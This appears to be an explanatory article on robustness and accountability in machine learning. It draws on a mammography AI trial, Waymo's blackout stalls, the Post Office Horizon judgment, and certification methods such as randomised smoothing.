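# Robustness and accountability in machine learning: how to show that a deployed system is robust enough

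## What robustness and accountability mean

In machine learning, robustness is the stability of something people care about, such as a system's accuracy, when stated conditions around the system change. Accountability is a relation between people or institutions in which one party has to explain and justify its conduct to another and may face consequences. Both words also have loose everyday meanings. The European Union's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

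An example from breast screening shows the problem that robustness research deals with. In the UK's National Health Service, two specialists read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and recommend whether to call the woman back for more tests. Google built a system to take over the second reading. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, first ran it on the stored mammograms of 115,973 women whom five screening services had seen around 2016. Of all the cancers that came to light within 39 months, the system had flagged 54.1% and the first human reader 43.7%. The system raised slightly more false alarms, but the difference was well inside the margin the team had fixed beforehand, and the system passed by the team's own criteria.

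In the winter of 2023–24 the team connected the system to two London services, where it read new mammograms without affecting patients' care. After about two weeks it was flagging 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The team had wanted the system's rate to stay within two percentage points of the readers' rate.

The system could still tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as before. It computes a score for each mammogram and flags the case if the score exceeds a threshold. A standard measure of such scores, the area under the curve (AUC), is the probability that a randomly chosen case with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen case without. The AUC was 0.98 in both the old and the new data. But the threshold came from 2016 data, and since then clinics had bought newer X-ray machines, human readers had become less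 likely to recall patients, and the mix of cases had changed. A higher threshold brought the system's rate down to 6.7% at one service, exactly at the limit, and 10% at the other, well above it. The human readers' rate was 4.7% at both services.

### From training to deployment

Developers of a system like this start with examples whose answers are known, here mammograms and the record of who turned out to have cancer. They divide the examples at random into three parts. A training algorithm adjusts the model, a mathematical function from inputs to outputs, until it makes few errors on the training part. The developers compare versions and settings on the validation part. They use the test part only at the end, and the share of right answers on it is the test score. Then they deploy the model on live data, often with nobody checking the inputs first.

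There is good mathematics behind the test score. Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, explain the kind of guarantee that statistics can offer, and Hoeffding's inequality is a simple instance. Let A be the model's true accuracy, Â its score on N independently drawn test cases, and ε a margin of error. Then

P(|Â − A| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²)

With 10,000 test cases and a margin of two percentage points, the right-hand side is about 0.0007, so the score is very unlikely to be off by more than two points.

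The guarantee holds only if the developers did not use the test cases to choose the model, which strictly speaking means that they can use a test set only once. The future cases must also come from the same probability distribution as the test cases, with the same kinds of input, in the same proportions, and with the same right answers. The inequality does not account for a change of conditions, so testing on a million more mammograms from 2016 would give a more precise estimate of the model's accuracy on 2016 mammograms but would not extend the guarantee to those from 2023.

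Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Freiesleben and Grote (2023) list many kinds in *Beyond generalization*. The inputs can change, as when a hospital buys a new scanner. The relationship between inputs and correct answers can also change. For example, loss of smell was a clear sign of COVID-19 in 2020 but a poorer one by the end of 2022, after the virus had mutated. The model itself can also cause a shift. Once a bank scores loan applicants by computer, some will make small transactions only to raise their score.

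Shifts are especially damaging when the model has learned a shortcut, a pattern that happens to predict the answer in the collected data but fails elsewhere. For example, a chest X-ray model might rely on notes that clinicians wrote on the images of sick patients. A random split puts such images in both the training and test sets, so the shortcut raises the test score and the developers don't notice the problem.

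Attackers are a separate problem. Noise that no human can see, added to a picture of a harmless mole, can make a classifier report a malignant tumour with high confidence. The difference between accident and attack matters for evidence. A new scanner does not search for the model's weakest point, so a fair sample of scanners tells a tester a good deal about the next one. An attacker does search, and will use the one input in a billion that any sample would miss. (The loan applicants sit somewhere in between.)

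### The four parts of a robustness claim

Researchers have used the word robustness for protection against all of these things, often without defining it. That is the complaint Freiesleben and Grote start from, and their definition has four parts. The *target* is what must stay stable. The *modifier* is what changes. The *domain* is the range of changes that the claim covers, and the *tolerance* is how much loss people will accept. A target T is robust to a modifier M over a domain D, with tolerance α, if and only if

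for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α

Here d is the distance between the target's value before the change and its value after someone has set the modifier to m.

For the mammography system, suppose the target is the share of women it flags, the modifier is the X-ray machine, and the domain is two machines from one manufacturer, the older Lorad Selenia and the newer Selenia Dimensions. Kelly and colleagues found a rate of 6.3% on the older machine and 10.9% on the newer, a distance of 4.6 points. The system is robust if the tolerance is five points, but not if it is two, a figure borrowed from the team's limit on the gap between the system and a human reader. If the target is instead the AUC and the modifier is the move from the 2016 data to the London clinics, the distance is zero to two decimal places and the system is robust.

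The claim "this model is robust" can be checked only once someone has specified the four parts, and how they specify them can determine whether the model counts as robust. The right tolerance depends on the stakes. Freiesleben and Grote would set a much tighter tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for a filter that catches emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

The *do* in the formula comes from the theory of causation and stands for an intervention, in which somebody changes the machine and leaves everything else alone. The comparison between the two mammography machines was looser, because the 77,840 women on the older machine and the 4,692 on the newer one were different women, perhaps with different risks. Some of the 4.6 points may come from differences between the women. To isolate the machine's effect, one would have to image the same women on both machines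 or assign women to machines at random.

The words "for every m" are demanding too. One bad scanner in a hundred makes the claim false, even if hardly any hospital owns one. Freiesleben and Grote point out that estimates of uncertainty work differently, because they weight each scenario by its probability and so can look reassuring when a disaster is possible but unlikely. Since a single failure is enough to refute a robustness claim, whoever makes one has a motive to keep the domain small. The domain can't be unlimited anyway, because the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory imply that there is always some distribution on which a model's performance drops.

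A robustness requirement can be too strict even when its domain contains only tiny changes. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, considers a program that reads handwritten digits. Suppose that whenever it reads an image as a 2, it must also read every realistic image within some small fixed distance as a 2. Suppose also that any two realistic images are connected by a chain of realistic images, each within that distance of the last. If the program reads the first image in a chain as a 2, it must also read the next one as a 2, and so on to the end of the chain, which may be a clear 7. A program that meets the requirement everywhere therefore reads either every realistic image as a 2 or none of them.

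Hornischer's main theorem drops the assumption about chains and derives the same collapse from four general principles about trustworthy behaviour. For a tester, this seems to mean that a useful classifier has to be fragile somewhere near the borders between its categories, and that a sensible domain allows this fragility. Hornischer regards a probabilistic notion of robustness as the most promising repair.

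### Stability and quality

The formula compares a system with itself, so a bad system can pass. For example, a screening program that flags nobody has a flag rate of 0% on every machine, at every date and in every country. It would even be 98.3% accurate on the data from the five services, because 98.3% of the women had no cancer. Freiesleben and Grote write that if a model does badly under ordinary conditions, "robustness is the least of its problems", and they treat good ordinary performance as a precondition for asking about robustness at all. But the formula doesn't include this precondition, so somebody can quote a robustness result without mentioning it.

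A floor cures this. Alongside the tolerance, a claim can state a minimum level L that the target must reach under every change in the domain:

for every m in D: (T | do(M = m)) ≥ L

Suppose a hospital moves two chest X-ray classifiers from old scanners to new ones. Classifier A finds 90% of pneumonias on the old scanners and 84% on the new ones. Classifier B finds 60% and then 59%. If robustness means that the detection rate drops by at most three percentage points, only B is robust, although A finds far more pneumonias on either scanner. If it means finding at least 80% of pneumonias, only A is robust.

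The tolerance is still useful because a drop of six points is a sign that classifier A depends on something about the old scanners, and its accuracy may fall further on the next scanner. Doctors who got used to 90% accuracy will also trust it too much at 84%. With an ordinary distance, a six-point improvement breaks the tolerance as well, so in practice people will want to count only losses. A claim fit for accountability needs the floor with or without the tolerance, because knowing that the classifier misses just as many cases on other scanners doesn't help a patient whose pneumonia it missed.

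### Neighbouring terms, and the difference between model and system

Accuracy is the share of correct answers a system gives under one set of conditions. Generalization usually means that this accuracy carries over to new cases from the same distribution, and a test score measures it. Robustness concerns performance when the distribution changes. Reliability is broader. It means dependable performance in use, and Grote and colleagues treat robustness as one part of it. Much of the rest of reliability depends on the people who use the system. For example, a radiologist has usually formed an opinion before seeing the system's flag, and testing the model alone can't show whether the radiologist decides better with the system than without it. It is also hard to check reliability by inspecting the inside of a large model, because it is hard to tell from there whether the model relies on the right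 features.

Grote and colleagues also worry about very large models that learn from much of the internet and are used for all sorts of tasks, as chatbots are. Testers can hardly know which test cases are new to such a model. And if users may use it for any task, nobody has defined the boundary of its domain.

A model is also only one component of a system, which includes sensors, other software, staff and fallbacks. For example, a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 put out traffic lights across nearly a third of the city, where Waymo runs driverless taxis. The driving software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's blog post *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the software sometimes sends a confirmation request to a remote worker, and the car stands still until the worker answers.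 At about 5 pm, requests began to arrive faster than the workers could answer them.

In written answers to a state regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more between noon and 11 pm, in an area where 829 of its cars had been driving. Not all of these happened at dark signals, the company pointed out, and some came from ordinary congestion. It suspended the service shortly before 6 pm. The county transportation authority's account of a later city hearing, SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, includes at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand, and an ambulance that lost 40 minutes. (Its figure of over 1,500 stalled robotaxis appears to count stops as cars.)

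A test of one car at one junction with its traffic lights out would probably have gone well. The weak point was that all the cars shared the same remote staff, who fell behind only when a great many cars needed them at once. Waymo had designed the confirmation procedure in its early days, and it had worked in smaller outages. Under the definition, the domain Waymo had covered was too small for the fleet it had by then.

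### Actor and forum

Waymo gave its count of stops because somebody had asked for it, and answering such requests is part of accountability. Much of the later writing on algorithms uses a definition that the political scientist Mark Bovens proposed in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). An *actor* must explain and justify what it did to a *forum*, which can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, and the consequences may be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, since otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

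This excludes much of what people call accountability, including transparency by itself, because nobody in particular has to examine what the actor publishes. In a blog post for the general public, Waymo gave the number of dark signals its cars had crossed but not the number of stops. It still withheld that number at a conference before the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) on 9 January 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo filed the number in reply to written questions from an administrative law judge, but said in a footnote that the disclosure was voluntary and that it reserved the right to withhold such data in future. This still counts as giving account, because Bovens accepts obligations that actors impose on themselves, but a forum that has to rely on such obligations is in a weak position.

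Accountability can also mean a virtue, a good quality in an organisation. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, separates this sense from the mechanism by which an actor answers to a forum. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) seems to have had the virtue in mind after the blackout, when Carrier Management (2025) reported that it was drafting rules so that remote drivers "meet high standards for safety, accountability and responsiveness". The virtue is hard to check, but an outsider can find out whether the mechanism requires anyone to answer.

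In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) derive four questions from Bovens's work: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. By circumstances they mean the nature of the obligation, or what the actor owes the forum it answers to. They also argue that robustness work is relevant to accountability because it requires researchers to define what they expect of a model.

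Establishing who was accountable, and to whom, takes some work even for a single evening in San Francisco. A fire at the electricity company's substation caused the power cut, but Waymo answered for its cars. Outsiders often struggle to work out who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. In the matching problem of many eyes, one actor faces several forums with different standards. The CPUC licenses Waymo's passenger service, and the DMV decides whether driverless cars may use public roads. City supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026, where Waymo apologised but, according to the SFCTA, declined to reveal its ratio of remote operators to cars. The supervisors could question and publicly criticise Waymo but could not withdraw its permits.

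An objection can fail because it was made to the wrong regulator, as one did in San Diego. Waymo had applied to the CPUC to carry passengers in more of California, and San Diego's transit agency objected, citing the blackout and the risk that stopped cars would block buses and trolleys. The commission's staff rejected the objection in *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), writing that they could judge only whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements, and that safe driving on public roads was a matter for the DMV. They required Waymo to explain how it would protect riders during major disruptions, and approved the expansion on 14 August. The DMV had already approved it on 21 November 2025, a month before the blackout.

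## Why a robustness claim can make someone answerable

San Diego's transit agency took its objection to the wrong regulator, but even the right one would have needed a standard to judge Waymo by. If nobody has said how long a driverless car may stand still in a power cut, the company can describe any delay as normal. Cooper and colleagues argue that work on robustness can help supply such standards. Developers have to state what they expect of a model in order to test whether it is robust. Other people can then see when the model departs from that expectation, look for the decision that led to the departure, and ask whoever made it to explain it.

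The London mammography trial went roughly this way. The team had set a limit on the gap between the system's flag rate and the human readers' rate, so when the gap exceeded it, the system had clearly failed. The team traced the failure to an outdated threshold. Without the limit, someone could have attributed the extra flags to caution.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

Helen Nissenbaum, a co-author, had described the underlying problem in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in what they did. She worried that, as computers took over work from people, there would be more and more harms that nobody answered for. She named four barriers to accountability, and Cooper and colleagues ask how machine learning has affected each.

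The barrier of *many hands*, which Bovens also describes, is the difficulty of identifying who caused a harm when many people contributed to a system. Even in 1996, several teams might write a program that relied on other companies' software and ran on faulty hardware. Machine learning involves even more people. Some define the task and collect the data, others train many versions of a model and pick the best, and others deploy and monitor it. Many developers also start from a model that another company has trained, such as the language model BERT, and adapt it to a use its makers may never have considered. If the adapted model fails, the makers may have said too little about what the original was for, or the developers who adapted it may have checked too little. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such a failure technically difficult but not impossible.

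Nissenbaum complained in 1996 that programmers spoke of "bugs" as natural hazards for which nobody could be blamed, which hid whether anyone was at fault. Better tools can make fault easier to see, because a bug that a standard check would have caught starts to look like negligence. Machine learning makes blame harder to assign, because a model that learns from examples will get some new cases wrong. Developers even distrust a model that scores 100%, since it has probably memorised its training data. The claim that errors are inevitable, often a mere excuse in 1996, is therefore often true now. It still doesn't excuse errors that come from a bad premise, such as the idea that a model can recognise criminals by their physical features.

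One barrier to accountability is blaming the computer, which Nissenbaum called *the computer as scapegoat*. This is like blaming the bullet in a shooting. The bullet played a part in the death but intended nothing. People now describe AI systems as intelligent and autonomous, which makes this blame sound more natural. Cooper and colleagues object even to the popular phrase "accountable algorithms", because it shifts the duty to answer from the owner to the algorithm. Developers can also blame chance, since training usually involves random steps.

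Nissenbaum used *ownership without liability* to describe how software companies claimed strong property rights in their products while their licences disclaimed responsibility for the damage those products caused. Companies now use trade secrecy to keep independent auditors away from their models. They also blame users for misusing products whose instructions were unclear or misleading. Cooper and colleagues call this treating the human user as the scapegoat, and give Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, as an example.

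People can agree on the events that led to a failure and still dispute whether someone's choice caused it. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) discusses a crash in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. The software had failed to detect her correctly, and the safety driver was distracted. The car's built-in emergency brake was off because it interfered with the self-driving functions. The article draws three graphs of what influenced what in the crash. In one, the driver affects the car's path directly, and in another only through the software. In the third, the driver has no influence, so anyone who accepts that graph can't hold the driver accountable.

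Data can rule out some graphs, but according to the article, more than one will usually fit. The article's own example seems easier, since a driver with a working brake pedal could clearly have changed the car's path. But that doesn't settle how much an employer may expect of someone whose job is to watch a machine that nearly always works.

### Six hundred errors, or nine hundred

To illustrate the problem, Cooper and colleagues imagine a system for detecting skin cancer that tests have shown to be 94% accurate. If hospitals use it on 10,000 patients, they should expect about 600 errors.

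Suppose a skin-lesion classifier with a promised accuracy of 94% makes exactly 600 errors in 10,000 cases, and one of them is a melanoma that it classed as harmless. When the patient asks who will answer for this, the developers can reply that the system performed as promised. Cooper and colleagues consider this an excuse, because it treats the 6% error rate as a fixed property of the system when it is the result of people's decisions. People decided that 94% was good enough for release and that the hospital could do without a second opinion.

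Somebody also set the threshold that divides the errors between missed cancers and false alarms. If 1,000 of the 10,000 patients have cancer, the system is 94% accurate whether it misses 50 cancers and raises 550 false alarms or misses 550 cancers and raises 50 false alarms. The patient can ask the developers and the hospital to justify all these decisions. The 94% figure isn't enough to justify them, but the developers and the hospital may have a good justification, for instance that dermatologists working alone would have missed more cancers.

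Now suppose the system makes 900 errors in 10,000 independent cases. If its true accuracy were 94%, the expected number would be 600, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance of a count at least this far from 600 would be less than 1 in 30 million. Either conditions have changed or the original test was misleading, and the developers have to explain the failure as well as defend the specification. Cooper and colleagues list negligence, poor generalization and distribution shift among the possible causes, and warn that developers may prefer to call the failure a bug.

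A single clinic would struggle to tell that the system makes too many errors. A clinic with 100 patients expects six errors, and would get nine or more about 15% of the time even if the system were exactly as good as promised, so nine errors there are weak evidence of a problem. The excess becomes obvious only to someone who can pool the results of a hundred such clinics and find 900 errors where 600 were expected. If only the developer can do this, no forum will learn of the excess unless the developer volunteers the figures.

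Individual patients also have difficulty proving that the developers' failure harmed them. If nothing distinguishes the 900 cases from each other, each has only a one-in-three chance of being among the extra 300. A court that asks whether the failure more likely than not caused a particular patient's harm could therefore reject all 900 claims, even though the failure harmed about 300 of the patients. Tracing the cause of the extra errors would help. If they came from one new type of camera, patients photographed with it would have a much stronger case than the rest. Cooper and colleagues also point out that it is unclear whether the developers owe an explanation to everyone they exposed to a higher risk or only to those who came to harm.

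### Switching between excuses

In a footnote, Cooper and colleagues describe how a developer can alternate between two excuses. A patient complains about a missed melanoma, and the developer points to the promised 94%. The patient objects that a good average doesn't justify a particular harm. The developer then concedes that this case was a bug, of the kind all software has. If the patient won't accept that either, the developer can go back to the 94% and say that the error is part of the specification.

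A developer who calls an error a bug admits that there is something to find and repair, while one who calls it within specification admits that somebody approved a specification that allows it. The developer can avoid both admissions only by never choosing between the two explanations. An accountability forum could therefore require the developer to classify each serious error, and then to repair the bug or justify the specification.

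A mathematical guarantee can make the excuse more persuasive, because a proven limit looks even less like a decision. Cooper and colleagues cite Northpointe, whose software estimated the risk that a defendant would commit another crime. When presented with evidence of bias, the company replied that different mathematical definitions of fairness are incompatible, and pointed to one under which the software did not appear biased.

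The mathematics behind this reply is sound. Suppose that 50 of 100 defendants in group A reoffend, and 20 of 100 in group B. The software labels 50 people in group A as high-risk, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 12 reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend. But among the people who do not reoffend, 40% in group A carry the label (20 of 50), compared with 10% in group B (8 of 80). When the underlying rates differ, an imperfect predictor can't in general equalise every such measure. The company still chose which measure to satisfy, and it could have explained that choice to the defendants it disadvantaged.

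Cooper and colleagues also concede that a robustness claim does not settle when developers must correct a deviation. The claim "94% accurate" does not determine whether 650 errors call for a warning, a retrained model or a withdrawal. Some industries have procedures for deciding this. On 8 April 2025 a driverless taxi from Zoox, a subsidiary of Amazon, braked too late and struck another vehicle in Las Vegas. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Who's Accountable When AI Fails*, the company recalled the software of 270 vehicles a month later and suspended its service while regulators investigated. Although the crash was minor, a good average safety record would have been a weak argument against repairing the fault.

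### The Horizon judgment

A British court has examined the claim that a computer system was robust. The system, Horizon, was the Post Office's accounting software and used no machine learning. The Post Office introduced it across its branches in 2000, and Fujitsu ran it. Subpostmasters, who ran the branches under contract, counted their cash and stock every few weeks and compared the count with Horizon's figures. If money seemed to be missing, the Post Office held them responsible for it. More than 500 of them, some of whom had criminal convictions by then, eventually sued in Bates v Post Office because they believed that faults in Horizon had caused the shortfalls.

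For years the Post Office answered critics by saying that no computer system is perfect but that Horizon is "robust". The trial judge, Fraser (2019), in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”*, described this word as central to the Post Office's defence. If Horizon was robust, the fault had to lie in the branch. In July 2016 the Post Office's solicitors wrote that its investigations pointed to "human error or dishonest conduct in branches" as the most likely cause of shortfalls. That same month, the Post Office's board approved a strategy paper that described its IT as "not fit for purpose". In its formal defence, the Post Office used both of the excuses that Cooper and colleagues describe, arguing that all IT systems have bugs and that Horizon had robust measures to catch them.

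A subpostmaster may not be to blame for a shortfall even if the software rarely makes errors. Suppose that 10,000 branches each close their accounts 12 times a year, and that the software creates a false shortfall in one closing out of 10,000. It is right 99.99% of the time but still creates 12 false shortfalls a year. If mistakes and theft in the branches account for another 12 unexplained shortfalls, the software causes half of the total. The subpostmasters' lawyers had argued the same thing without numbers, saying that the small chance of error the Post Office admitted would produce just the pattern their clients described. Fraser also started from the shortfall and asked how likely Horizon was to have caused it.

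During the closing speeches the judge, Fraser, asked both sides what "robust" meant. The subpostmasters' lawyers found the word hard to define and thought it closer to public relations than to a performance standard. The Post Office asked for more time, then submitted that the meaning was a matter for experts. Its expert, Dr Worden, held that a system is always robust against some particular risk, so one has to ask which risks it is robust against and how much of each remains. Those two questions are close to the modifier and the tolerance in Freiesleben and Grote's definition. Fraser took the word to mean a system's ability to withstand or overcome adverse conditions, and how well it manages the risks of its inevitable imperfections.

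This definition contains no number and leaves much room for argument. The parties had also agreed on a more testable question, whether Horizon was "extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls in branches". Fraser found that Horizon did not meet this standard until 2017. The original version, which ran until 2010, was "not remotely robust", and its successor was only slightly better. Worden himself accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with lasting effects on branch accounts. One appeared in about 60 branches in 2010. If a subpostmaster pressed "cancel" at a certain point while closing the accounts, a discrepancy vanished from the branch's screen but stayed in the central records. Another dated from about 2000, and a Fujitsu employee wrote in 2006 that it still affected several branches most weeks. Fraser called the Post Office's belief in an extremely low risk "wholly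 complacent".

The finding depended partly on what counted as part of Horizon. Every year since 2006, Post Office staff had issued more than 100,000 corrections to branch accounts after comparing Horizon's data with the records of banks and other clients. Worden counted these corrections among the safeguards that made Horizon robust. Fraser excluded them because the parties' agreed definition covered equipment and software but not this manual work. Including human work in the system can be reasonable, as it is for Waymo's remote staff. But if Horizon was robust only with these corrections, the Post Office could not use its robustness as a reason to trust the uncorrected figures. Some corrections were also wrong, including 23% of those that concerned the bank Santander and that subpostmasters had disputed.

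Investigators need records to trace an error to somebody's choice. Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's Horizon accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, and the entries would look like the subpostmaster's own. Before 2009 Fujitsu kept no logs of its most powerful user accounts, and from then until July 2015 the logs showed only when somebody had logged on or off. The subpostmasters had too little data to investigate a shortfall themselves. Horizon by design had no button for disputing a figure, so they had to ring a helpline to object, and they had to accept Horizon's figures before they could open for the next accounting period.

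Experts on both sides agreed that the 2017 version of Horizon was "relatively robust", partly because people had found and fixed errors in live use. The Post Office's internal *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019) lists this as the only positive finding in a case the Post Office had otherwise lost "on virtually every point". Fraser did not allow the Post Office to use the new version's robustness as evidence that earlier versions were robust. Similarly, a robustness claim about one version of any regularly updated product is no evidence about earlier versions.

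Horizon supports part of Cooper and colleagues' argument. Once the parties had tied "robust" to a definite expectation about shortfalls, evidence could refute the claim. But the Post Office had for years called the system robust in public without stating a tolerance, and during that time the claim protected the Post Office and left the subpostmasters to answer for the shortfalls. That changed only when a court could demand documents and question witnesses, nearly twenty years after the system was introduced. Even then, Fraser did not decide who at the Post Office had known what, or whether a bug had caused any particular claimant's loss. Horizon's engineers could at least look for faults in code and configuration data. Errors in a trained model are likely to be even harder to trace, because there is often no single line to correct.

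### Fairness as a precedent

Cooper and colleagues think that the barriers can be overcome, as they were in algorithmic fairness. When researchers found that models treated some groups worse than others, most traced the problem to biased or unbalanced training data and devised training methods to counteract it, rather than calling it a bug or an inevitable result of learning from an unequal society. They could also have agreed on a tolerable amount of unfairness and built models that stayed within it, but that would have given developers another margin to use as an excuse. Unfairness instead became something that developers ought to look for and correct. Cooper and colleagues would like the research community to treat failures of robustness in the same way.

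The precedent is good evidence that a profession can change its mind about what is inevitable, but weaker evidence that anybody had to answer for the harm. A norm among researchers does not oblige a company to explain itself, and Northpointe could use the technical literature on fairness in its defence. Cooper and colleagues themselves criticise research on bail decisions for concentrating on the algorithms and missing injustices in the system around them.

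Fairness also had advantages that robustness may lack. Laws against discrimination were decades old, and many of the people affected belonged to groups that organisations already represented. Patients who get a wrong result because of a new camera have only the camera in common, and they probably don't know that it affected their results.

The precedent is also in some tension with the idea of a robustness claim, which needs a tolerance. Cooper and colleagues were glad that fairness researchers had not settled for one. One can reconcile the two by treating the tolerance as a decision that somebody has to defend, and to tighten when better methods appear. A 6% error rate that was reasonable when the developers released the skin-cancer system may be negligent five years later.

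### Replies to the argument

Developers cannot always say in advance what they expect of a system. Scaramuzza (2025), in *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems*, reports on a European laboratory that built a chatbot for education and entertainment. The language model gave inconsistent results, so the developers ran their tests repeatedly and built large benchmarks, at considerable cost. They still did not know when the chatbot's performance was "good enough". They also concluded from one benchmarking exercise that robustness alone does not guarantee a responsible and accountable deployment. This is a brief account of a single project, but the difficulty is probably common. People may disagree about what counts as an error in a chatbot, which makes its errors harder to count than those of a skin-cancer classifier.

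Philosophers disagree about what separates moral responsibility from other kinds, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes it as overlapping with accountability, liability and blameworthiness. Cooper and colleagues deliberately combine the moral and institutional sides of accountability. In their view, being to blame for a harm is almost always enough to make someone an accountable actor, and having suffered the harm is almost always enough to give someone a place in the forum to which that actor must answer.

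*Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* argues for distinguishing responsibility from accountability. It uses "responsibility" to mean everyday praise and blame, which vary from one setting to another. In an accountability framework, an institution uses rules to reward or punish particular conduct. The article argues that such frameworks can bring moral benefits that ordinary praise and blame cannot, and that organisations therefore often have good moral reasons to adopt them.

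The separation is useful for the 600 expected errors. A hospital could require a named manager to explain every missed melanoma to a review board within a month, whether or not anyone had done wrong. The patient would get an explanation, and the board might notice a pattern long before anyone could prove negligence. Cooper and colleagues could accept this rule, so the two positions are closer in practice than they sound. They allow an organisation to designate an accountable person who did not directly cause the harm, for example because that person can explain it. They also favour strict liability, under which victims receive compensation without proving fault.

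They may still differ over what happens when the manager's explanation is poor. If no blame can ever follow, the monthly report may become a formality. But blame without a framework can be much worse. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters, who had the least access to the records.

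## Proofs and stress tests over a stated range of changes

For years the Post Office called Horizon robust without stating a tolerance. A developer who states a tolerance and the range of changes it covers can support a claim of robustness before the system goes into use. They can either prove that performance stays within the tolerance for every change in the range, or test some of the changes and count the failures.

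Suppose a classifier is claimed to still recognise a car after any rotation of the photo by up to five degrees. If a tester tries 1,000 random rotations and sees no mistakes, the classifier probably handles most rotations correctly. But a classifier that fails on 0.3% of rotations would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 tries. This test may be enough if the concern is a camera getting knocked out of position, but an attacker would look for a rotation that fails, and only a proof can show that none exists.

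### Randomised smoothing

Proofs about neural networks are hard because nobody can check every possible input. In 2019, exact methods worked only on networks with up to about 100,000 internal values, and only if developers had trained them in ways that limited what they could learn. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) avoids these limits by proving the robustness of a modified classifier. Other researchers had already proposed the modification, and the paper derives the largest guarantee the modification can give.

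The method starts from any image classifier f, the base classifier. To classify an image x, a program makes many copies of it and adds random noise ε to every pixel value in each copy. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, on a scale where a pixel value runs from 0 to 1. The base classifier labels every copy, and the smoothed classifier g returns the most common label:

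g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

If somebody changes the image slightly, the noisy copies change slightly too, but most of them could equally well have come from the original image. The vote therefore can't shift much. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy of the original gets the winning label. Cohen and colleagues asked which base classifier, of all those with this p, would suffer most from a change of size d. It turns out to be one that divides the space of images along a flat boundary at right angles to the change. For that classifier, the winning label's share of the vote falls from p to

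Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The label keeps its majority as long as this is more than one half, which is the case whenever d is smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Every other base classifier does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for any network, however large. (If the runner-up is known to get a share of at most q, which may be less than 1 − p, the radius grows to σ/2 · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)).)

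The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. A change of size 1 could take a single pixel from one extreme to the other, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255. With noise of σ = 0.5 and a winning probability of at least 0.99, the certified radius R is σΦ⁻¹(0.99), which is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. A change of size 1 could reduce the winning probability to no less than 63%.

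Nobody knows p exactly, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p. The chance that the certificate is wrong is at most 0.1%. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is about 0.99. The program abstains if the bound is one half or less. Certifying one photo from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, took 110 seconds. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the radius for σ = 0.5 is only about 1.9.

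A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same, but the label may be wrong. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate of at least a given radius. This share can serve as the minimum accuracy in a robustness claim. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reached 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1, 19% at radius 2 and 12% at radius 3.

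The noise also lowers accuracy on unchanged photos. ResNet-50, the base network, normally labels about 76% of ImageNet photos correctly. The smoothed version that did best at radius 0.5 labeled 67% of unchanged photos correctly, and the one that did best at radius 3 labeled 44% correctly. The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so a company that obtained a certificate and then installed the base network because it was faster would have no guarantee.

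### Larger models and faster certificates

Another kind of certificate is deterministic and relies on a Lipschitz constant of the network, a number K such that the output never changes by more than K times the change in the input. If a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of its output f(x), its label cannot change within a distance of |f(x)| / K from x.

The difficulty is finding a K that is small enough to be useful. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid K for the whole network. But if each of 20 layers can at most double a change, the product is about a million, even if no real change grows by nearly that much. The certified radius is then close to zero. Developers can avoid this by building the network from operations that preserve distances, as a rotation does, so that K is 1. Such networks were slow to train, and most had no more than 32 million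 parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) introduced a way to preserve distances during training that takes less computation, and scaled such networks to between one and two billion parameters. On ImageNet, these networks improved certified accuracy by up to 8% at radius 1 over earlier networks of this kind, and performance was still improving as the networks grew.

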